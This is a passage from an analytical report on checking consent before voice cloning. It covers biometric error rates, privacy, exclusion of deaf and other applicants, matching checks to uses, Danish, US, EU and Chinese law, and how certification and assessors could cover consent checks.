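| Genuine subjects | 99,000 | 1% wrongly rejected (FNMR) | 990 refused |
| Impostors who rely on a chance resemblance | 1,000 | 0.01% wrongly matched (FMR) | 0.1 expected to pass |
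| Impostors who all use presentation attacks of a tested kind | 1,000 | 7% accepted (IAPAR) | 70 expected to pass |

The second and third rows cover the same 1,000 impostors under alternative assumptions. Deliberate impostors are the main concern for a cloning service, so 70 is more relevant than 0.1.

The service accepts about 98,000 genuine requests, so roughly one accepted request in 1,400 comes from an impostor, which is fairly reassuring. But it refuses 930 impostors and 990 genuine people, so a refused applicant is slightly more likely to be genuine than not. If the service treats every refusal as attempted fraud, it will accuse hundreds of innocent people.

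The table also leaves out the honest people whom the liveness detector rejects. If the detector wrongly rejects 5% of honest people, the most that DHS allowed in its tests, and its errors are unrelated to those of the face comparison, the number of honest people refused rises from 990 to about 5,900, or about six in seven of all refusals.

If everyone could try once more and second attempts were independent of first ones, the comparison would wrongly refuse about 10 honest applicants instead of 990, but about 135 impostors would pass instead of 70. Real attempts are not independent, so both changes would be smaller.

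Some of the assumptions favor the service. NIST's limits suit faces, and a service with only audio would do worse. The best speaker recognition model in the OpenSVBench tests had an average equal error rate of about 10%. At that rate, a service that kept false matches to 1 in 10,000 would refuse more than 9,800 of the 99,000 genuine subjects, though a system tuned to the service's own recordings should do better.

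The 7% rate doesn't cover untested kinds of fake or media that bypasses the camera, either of which could succeed far more often. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 impostors use an untested attack that works 80% of the time. About 40 of them would pass, along with about 67 of the other 950, so that 5% would account for more than a third of the successes. Their share would probably grow over time, since people tend to repeat methods that work, and others copy them. Reality Defender reported that all its attempts on Sora succeeded, so 80% isn't an extreme figure.

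The example counts a request as genuine if the right person takes the check, even if somebody has misled them. If 100 of the 99,000 subjects thought they were doing a sound check, about 99 of them would pass the face comparison, which is more than the total number of successful impostors. Better detectors would not reduce this number, but clear wording in the consent statement or a conversation with a trained employee might.

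Nobody has published the share of cloning requests that come from impostors, so the 1% in this example is only an illustration. With 100 impostors instead of 1,000, about seven would pass, while the number of honest people refused would hardly change. A service that faces few impostors should therefore be slower to add a strict check, unless even one impostor who passed could do great harm.

### Privacy

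Higher levels of assurance require the service to collect more sensitive data. After identity proofing, the cloning company or its supplier may hold a clean recording of the narrator's voice, a video of their face and a copy of their passport. A thief could use this material to make a clone and impersonate the narrator elsewhere, and the narrator could not change their voice the way they would change a stolen password.

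EPIC and the ACLU raised a similar concern about government identity checks and urged NIST to favour biometric comparison on the person's own device, so that fewer organisations collect the data. This works for unlocking a phone but not as well for consent checks, because the person holding the device may be the impostor. For remote face checks, ETSI requires the comparison to happen in an environment the company controls.

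A better compromise is for a specialist to check the person's identity and tell the cloning service only whether they passed. ETSI allows a result as simple as "success" or "failure". The cloning service then never holds the passport, and a performer can use a stage name there. The service still needs to link the person who passed to the voice it will copy, so the specialist would also have to compare the voices or pass on the video.

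Services also have to decide how long to keep the evidence. The consent recording is the narrator's best proof of what they agreed to, and deleting it too early would mostly help a dishonest publisher. But the service has little use for the biometric measurements once the comparison is finished. HeyGen deletes its face measurements within minutes, which seems right. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that companies delete all of a person's biometric data on request, and that those that refuse publish their reasons.

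Privacy law makes checking legally riskier. EU data protection law treats biometric data that a company uses to identify someone as a special category, which generally requires explicit consent. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect voiceprints without permission, and EPIC and the ACLU noted in 2023 that lawsuits over voiceprints had multiplied. A service can therefore reduce its legal risk by not comparing voices at all. That would be a bad reason to keep relying on self-declaration, particularly since a clone captures much of the same information as a voiceprint.

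### People whom the checks exclude

Checks that rely on speech are hardest on people whose speech is unusual. Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self*, worked with 27 people, nearly all deaf or hard of hearing, to design better text-to-speech tools. They explain that some deaf people may want to clone their own voice because speaking is exhausting, and cite earlier research in which commercial speech recognition got more than 70% of words wrong for deaf speakers, even highly intelligible ones.

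Atemnkeng and colleagues did not test consent checks, but their work fairly clearly implies that a service that transcribes a fresh phrase and compares it with the expected words would reject nearly every attempt by a speaker whose words it mostly gets wrong. The project's safeguards included explicit consent mechanisms, so people who want this protection may be among those who can't pass the check.

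A simple fix could be for an employee to listen to the recording or, as with people who have lost their speech, accept a typed or signed statement on video. These options should be easy to find before somebody has failed three times.

Requiring documents and devices excludes some people. According to EPIC and the ACLU, US states required people claiming unemployment benefits during the pandemic to upload documents and take selfies. People without a smartphone camera or reliable internet struggled to claim, and those whom the software rejected waited hours in online queues to speak to an employee. The two groups also report that migrants and immigrant-rights workers saw a liveness check used by the US border agency make more errors for Black and Indigenous people, especially in poor lighting.

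Being refused a clone is usually less serious than being refused unemployment benefits. An exception is someone who is losing their speech to a disease and may have only a few months to record a voice they will use for the rest of their life. Turning this person away because they have no current passport, or because their speech has become slurred, does more harm than wrongly refusing a marketing department.

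NIST's main remedy is the trusted referee, a trained employee who handles cases the standard process can't. Temoshok and colleagues list people who may need one, including disabled and older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people without a bank account. The final guideline recommends referees at IAL1 and IAL2 but doesn't require them. A company that uses referees must tell the public how to reach one.

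Referees look affordable for a cloning service. In the worked example, which includes the liveness detector, the service refuses about 6,800 requests a year, including those from impostors. If every refused applicant asked for a referee and each session took 15 minutes, the sessions would take about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. However, the example assumes that sessions are spread evenly through the year, and the long queues during the pandemic came from a sudden rise in demand.

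Some of the 930 rejected impostors would ask for a referee too, hoping a sympathetic employee would be easier to fool than software. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require a referee's session to follow the same rules as other sessions at that level. A cloning service should also show the referee why the software refused the request.

### Matching the rung to the use

For a private voice assistant, having the speaker read a fresh phrase aloud is probably enough. If someone wants an assistant to read messages in their own voice, the service can build the clone from the consent recording, as Hugging Face proposes, keep the clone inside the assistant and block audio exports. An identity document would add little, because the person most affected is the one using the assistant. If the user wants the assistant to sound like their mother, she has to read the phrase, which should mention the assistant.

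This recommendation depends on the restrictions. An assistant that lets its user download the audio works as a general voice-cloning service, and anyone who wanted to misuse a voice would choose the product with the lighter check.

A paid advertisement justifies identity proofing on top of protected live capture, because the advertiser has a financial reason to stretch an old agreement and the public will assume that the subject endorses the product. The extra burden is small, since a ten-minute check is a minor expense in most advertising budgets and the advertiser usually needs the performer's legal name for payment anyway. The phrase should name the advertiser, the product and the end date, and the service should send a notice to the validated address before the advertisement runs.

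The audiobook falls between these two cases. If the narrator takes part in person, protected live capture and a record limited to one title seem sufficient. If an agent signs for the narrator, the service also needs identity proofing.

Requests to clone a public figure should go through attended proofing. Recordings of politicians and celebrities are plentiful, so a voice comparison provides almost no protection. The impostors are also likely to be more skilled, and the victims include everyone who believes the result. The service should contact the figure's office using details it found itself, and an employee should then speak to the figure, preferably in person. Few requests would need this, and most public figures already have staff who could arrange it. If the office doesn't reply, the service should refuse the request.

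Even attended proofing can't show that a politician will approve of every sentence the clone speaks. A service could require a public figure or a named staff member to approve each script. This would be fast enough for a campaign video but too slow for a live assistant.

Requesters will sometimes describe a use that needs only a light check and later use the clone for something else. The service should therefore attach the permitted use to the clone and require the stricter check before allowing a wider use. If a user who made a private assistant later asks to put the voice in an advertisement, the service should treat that as a new request, even if the voice is the user's own.

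## Who could require, test and certify the checks

Cloning services mostly decide for themselves how much evidence of consent to collect. Lawmakers could change that by requiring the subject's consent, requiring the service to verify it, or specifying who must prove it in a dispute. Several laws and bills already require consent. Fewer address proof of consent, and none of those discussed below clearly requires a service to confirm that the subject agreed.

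### Denmark's proposal

On 8 October 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill that would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's looks or voice without that person's consent. A central aim is to make social media and other platforms remove them quickly, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Stampe hoped the law would take effect at the new year, after earlier drafts had set dates of 31 March and 1 July 2026. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that satire, parody and political criticism would stay legal unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe admits this line will be hard to draw and leaves it to the courts.

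The Ministry of Culture explained how the rules would work in drafts that came before the bill, so the bill may differ in detail. The version it sent to the European Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, contains one rule for everybody and another for performers. The general rule forbids making a realistic imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. It does not forbid making the clone or playing it at a private party. If the audiobook publisher clones the narrator without permission, it breaks the rule when it releases the book, and the cloning service has probably not broken it.

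The draft clearly requires whoever publishes an imitation to prove that the person consented. The consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and must cover making the imitation public. OpenAI's sentence would probably fall short because it covers creating a voice model but not publishing the imitation. A recording in which the narrator names the publisher and the book would be much better evidence. The publisher therefore has a good reason to want a proper consent record from its cloning service, even though the rule places no duty on the service.

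In July 2025 the ministry consulted on an earlier version, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, which adds that a breach doesn't depend on intent. A publisher that accepted a convincing fake of the narrator's consent would therefore still be in breach.

People could withdraw consent at any time and in any form, but earlier publication would remain lawful. If the consent was part of a contract, contract law would govern the withdrawal, which would not in itself end the contract. A narrator who changed their mind halfway through a two-year licence might therefore owe the publisher something. A good consent record would include an address for withdrawals, but the draft doesn't require the publisher to provide one.

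The sanctions are mild, since the general rule carries no fine and the person imitated has to pursue the case. A court could award compensation or order a platform to remove the imitation. The ministry expects the rule to work mainly by making unauthorised imitations illegal content, which platforms have to act on under the EU's Digital Services Act. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes the same route. This helps people who find a copy of themselves online, but does nothing when somebody asks a service to make one.

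Narrators would also benefit from the rule for performers, which covers a digital imitation of an author reading from a book. Anyone who broke it intentionally or negligently would have to pay for the use and compensate the performer for further damage. Consent under this rule follows existing copyright practice, and the draft lets organisations manage performers' rights collectively because clearing many uses one by one would be too difficult. A collecting society could then give permission, and comparing the narrator's voice with the sample would not show whether the society had the authority to do so. The ministry ruled out collective licences under the general rule because physical characteristics are so closely tied to the person.

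The drafts also changed on labelling. The general rule in the July 2025 draft did not cover imitations openly presented as such. In the later draft, a clear label is assumed only to make confusion less likely. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* reports that on 3 February 2026 the Commission objected that the labels required by the EU's AI Act should not affect whether the law protects someone against an imitation. Communia (2026), which campaigns for the public domain, describes the worry that a labelled deepfake could escape the rule. That would matter a good deal to the narrator, because a publisher could then imitate them without consent by adding a line to the credits.

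The Commission also questioned the extra liability for platforms and the duration of the performers' rule, which would last until 50 years after death. Communia explains that platforms might in effect have to filter uploads for imitations of performances. To avoid blocking licensed clones, a platform would need to know who had consented to what, and no register of such consent is in general use.

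### Replica laws in the United States

American law starts from the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity and varies by state. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining right of publicity*, reports that 35 states recognised it as of 2020, and that protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California and potentially for ever in Tennessee. A service that clones a dead actor may therefore need the estate's permission in one state but not in another.

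New York requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice in advertising or trade. The New York judge let a right-of-publicity claim under this statute proceed against Lovo. In most such cases the person suing has to show that the defendant used their identity without consent, whereas the Danish draft would require the defendant to prove consent. A narrator can testify that they never agreed, but if the service holds a recording of their cloned voice agreeing, the narrator has to discredit it.

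Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives cloning services an indirect reason to verify consent. It makes people liable for distributing technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general cloning service can argue that its main purpose is authorised copying, and a working consent check would support that argument better than a box that users tick to claim they have consent.

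California's AB 2602 voids a contract clause that lets a digital replica replace a performer's in-person work if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and the performer had no lawyer or union. A California narrator who agreed to "any use" of a clone without a lawyer or union would probably not be bound by that clause. The law is one of the few that address the problem alleged in the Lovo case, where people consented to a different use from the one that occurred.

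*Is This Real?*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that other states are adding civil and criminal liability for AI replicas. To reduce legal risk, it advises companies to use safeguards such as testing, limits on what users can request and procedures for handling complaints. Companies can choose which of these to adopt.

Members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. It had not become law by October 2026, when Rijo still described the right of publicity as a matter of state law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. As introduced, the bill would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A licence from a living adult would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and could last no more than ten years. Those terms would make a good template for a consent record. But the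 bill, much like Tennessee's law, targets products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas. It doesn't require an ordinary cloning service to check whose signature is on the licence.

### Labels in Europe, prompts in China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires disclosure whether or not the person copied has consented. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and those who use a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A publisher could comply while selling an audiobook in a voice it had no permission to copy, although the marking might help the narrator prove that the recording was synthetic.

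EU data protection law comes closer to a duty to check. The ministry's July 2025 draft notes that an imitation of a voice can be personal data if people can identify the speaker from it. Under Article 7 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent to process personal data must be able to demonstrate that consent. A self-declaration by the publisher is poor evidence of what the narrator agreed to. However, the duty to demonstrate consent does not apply if the company claims one of the other legal grounds for processing data.

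China has regulated the cloning services themselves since January 2023, when its provisions on "deep synthesis" took effect. A service that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The service must also verify its users' real identities, but it does not seem to have to verify that the person consented. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

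In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor in a case much like the Lovo one. A company had given the actor's recordings to a software developer, which turned them into a synthetic voice. The company owned the rights to the recordings, but the court held that those rights didn't include permission to make an AI version of the actor's voice.

| Measure | What needs consent | Does the service have to verify it? | Who has to prove it |
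|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, drafts before the October 2026 bill | Publishing a realistic imitation | No | Whoever publishes |
| New York statute | Advertising or trade use, in writing | No | Usually the person suing shows that there was none |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Use of a voice or likeness | No, though makers of tools primarily for unauthorised copying are liable | Usually the person suing |
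| US NO FAKES Act, 2025 text, not law | Digital replicas, by signed licence | No | Usually the person suing |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing | No | Not applicable |
| GDPR | Processing personal data, unless another ground applies | It must be able to demonstrate consent | The company relying on it |
| China's deep synthesis provisions | Editing faces and voices | It must prompt the user, and verify the user's identity | The provisions don't settle this |

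### What existing certificates cover

None of these laws specifies a test that a cloning service could pass to show that it had done enough. The closest equivalents are certificates for identity checks and biometric software. Vendors use "certification" to describe several different things. A laboratory tests a product and reports the results. A certification body compares evidence with published criteria and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body confirms that the laboratory or certifier is competent. Each of these can apply to an algorithm, one version of a product, or a whole process.

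NIST's evaluation of face software is the narrowest kind of test. NIST ran algorithms on stored images, and the evaluation doesn't cover the camera, the app, or the threshold a customer later chooses.

Laboratories test individual products against CEN/TS 18099. iBeta began selling these tests in June 2026, at levels up to the specification's highest. According to iBeta's standards expert, David Yambay, in Biometric Update, products at the top level must stop attacks scoring up to 49, compared with 39 at the Substantial level. Certificates can be narrow. Persona's High result was for Android alone, and the High certificate held by Identomat, an identity company, covers only its framework for iPhone apps.

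The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, also certifies components. Accredited laboratories in its face verification programme test products that compare a selfie with the portrait on an identity document, including how well they resist presentation attacks. A cloning service could use such a product to check that a live person matches the portrait on a licence in the narrator's name. The programme doesn't test whether the voice the publisher wants to copy belongs to that person.

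The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit industry body, assesses services against NIST's identity guidelines. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara published criteria for the July 2025 revision on identity proofing in March 2026 and on authentication in July, and was still writing those for federation, the passing of log-in results between organisations. Gracie Liberman of Kantara describes the criteria as turning NIST's requirements into "things an assessor can check". Such an assessment is much closer to certifying a whole process, since it can cover documents, staff training and complaints as well as software.

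Companies with Kantara certificates for the previous version of the guidelines can keep them until their next assessment. Assessments take place every three years, so a company assessed against the old version in mid-2026 could hold a valid certificate until mid-2029 without meeting the new requirements on injection attacks. Certification also can't be stricter than the guidelines, and NIST sets no maximum for the share of forged media that a company's software can miss.

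European schemes involve the state more directly. A company that issues "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures needs an audit by an accredited body at least every two years, and a national supervisor can withdraw its status. ETSI's grades will apply to the company's identity checks from August 2027. In the UK, accredited certifiers assess identity services against the government's digital identity trust framework, and the government keeps a public register of the services that pass. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave that arrangement a legal basis. These schemes cover how a company establishes who someone is, but not whether that person has agreed to be copied.

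### Why certified parts don't make a certified consent check

Suppose a cloning service uses the best components available, including an iPhone framework with a High-level injection certificate and a Kantara-approved company that checks the narrator's identity document. The narrator passes both checks and reads "lantern, river" and a few other unrelated words aloud. Every certificate is accurate, and the service knows who the narrator is. But it has no evidence that the narrator agreed to an audiobook, because no certifier reviewed the words the narrator was asked to read.

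The test also doesn't cover the consent record. Neither certifier would notice if the service lost the end date, ignored a withdrawal, or let the publisher use the clone for an advertisement. An identity audit may include records of consent to biometric processing, but that is different from consent to being cloned.

A service may also accept requests through routes with weaker checks than the one certified. For example, 95% of requests might come through the certified app and 5% through an API that accepts uploaded files. The average result over all requests would look excellent, but an impostor could choose the API every time. The certificate would describe the checks faced by nearly all honest customers but hardly any fraudsters.

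Combining the components creates a further gap. The identity company checks that a face matches a passport, and the cloning service separately checks that two voice recordings match. Unless the service records the face and voice together, the passport could belong to the narrator and the recordings to somebody else. Each supplier could still pass its own test, because neither is responsible for linking the two results.

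Some results may not hold in another company's product. Yambay says that iBeta doesn't require the injection detector to be tested in isolation, and that it gives a product credit if any other part of the system blocks the attack. This is sensible for judging whether the whole system is safe. But a cloning service that puts only the detector in an app without those other defences can't rely on the result.

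An assessor could examine the consent check as a whole, although no scheme described here does so. They would first list every way to obtain a clone, including each price plan, the API, and requests from the service's own staff, then try to get past the check on each route using a volunteer's voice. They would ask people who had read the consent statement what they thought they had agreed to. They would also withdraw consent for a test clone and see how long it kept working.

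The most informative step would be to contact a random sample of the people whose clones the service had made. If the assessor reached 300 and all confirmed that they had agreed, the rate of unauthorised clones among reachable people would probably be below 1%, using the 3 ÷ n formula for tests with no failures. The people the assessor couldn't reach matter more, because a dishonest requester would have supplied false contact details. The assessor should therefore report them separately instead of dropping them from the sample. This method would also find cases where the subject was misled, which better detectors would miss. Like a notice to the subject, it depends on the service having genuine contact details.

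### Choosing an assessor

The possible assessors differ mainly in how free they are to report bad news and what they can do about it.

| Assessor | Independence | Speed of revision | Access | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service itself | None | Days | Complete | None from outside |
| Testing laboratory | Partial; the vendor is the customer | Quick for new attacks, slow for the standard | The product version supplied | Can withhold a pass |
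| Accredited auditor | Better, since another body supervises the auditor | Tied to criteria and to audits every two or three years | Records, staff and procedures | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Industry body | Varies with who funds and governs it | Months | Whatever its criteria or contracts allow | Loss of a mark, or a claim for breach of contract |
| Regulator or court | Best | Often years | Legal power to demand records | Orders and compensation; fines where the law provides for them |

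Self-assessment is the quickest option, and it lets a cloning company test its own check against each new model before any laboratory sees the model. But it gives outsiders little reason to trust the check, as the history of Speechify Studio's script-reading step suggests.

Laboratories and auditors are slower because they depend on written standards. Yambay says European standards come out much faster than ISO's, which need more debate, and calls the European injection specification a "stopgap measure". Kantara took about eight months to turn NIST's identity-proofing requirements into criteria and about a year for authentication, which seems fairly quick for this kind of work but is slow compared with the release of new speech models. A scheme could reduce the delay by fixing the procedure and the pass mark in the standard while letting assessors update the collection of fakes used for testing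 at any time.

Industry bodies can work through contracts instead of certificates. Under the 2025 commercials agreement between the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and advertisers' representatives, producers must give 48 hours' notice before they create or use a performer's digital replica, and must obtain written consent, as Rijo reports. A replica that replaces in-person work also costs 1.5 times the standard session fee. The notice gives performers time to object, and the union can pursue breaches they discover. The agreement protects only people who work under it, so it would not help a schoolteacher whose voice a stranger copied from a video.

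Regulators and courts have the strongest powers, but those powers depend on what the law requires. Under Denmark's draft rules, a court could order the removal of an unauthorised audiobook, though it would have no reason to inspect the cloning service's checks unless they became evidence. Data protection authorities could probably go further, since they can ask a company to demonstrate the consent it relies on, but they have many other companies to supervise.

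### Who pays for the test

The vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory. iBeta still has reason to report accurately, because its reputation depends on failing weak products and its customers need passes that people believe. But a vendor can announce a pass without disclosing earlier failures. If a weak product has a one in five chance of passing a test by luck, a vendor that tries five times has about a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵) and can announce only that one. Laboratories could prevent this by publishing a notice before each test begins, so that people could see when a result was missing.

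Some of the people who write the standards also sell tests. Yambay says iBeta is "actively working on the ISO version" of the injection standard, and the company plans to offer tests against it. Carta edits the European specification and directs a laboratory that certifies products against it. Excluding them would probably produce worse standards, because there are few experts in this area. But a laboratory gains when a standard requires more testing, or the kind of testing it already sells.

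Detection vendors have a more direct conflict of interest. Reality Defender's account of its test on Sora may be correct, but a company that sells detection tools shouldn't decide which cloning services are certified. A similar problem arises if a cloning company supplies the detector for its own consent check and tests it only on its own output, which the detector is most likely to recognise.

NIST's rules offer a partial model. Companies must publish the results of independent tests of their comparison algorithms, but they have to share their results on forged media only with organisations that rely on their checks and ask for them. A scheme for cloning should require companies to publish both, because the person being cloned is not a customer and has no contractual right to request them. The published results would have to include error rates for each kind of fake, the product version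 and the routes tested, without describing how to repeat a successful attack.

The people who benefit from clones could pay for such a scheme. If Denmark's rule on proof becomes law, publishers there would have a reason to pay more for a service with independently audited records, and advertisers bound by union contracts may want the same evidence. Private individuals lack that purchasing power, so a regulator would have to act for them. It could start small, by opening ordinary accounts and trying to clone a consenting employee's voice, as Consumer Reports did.
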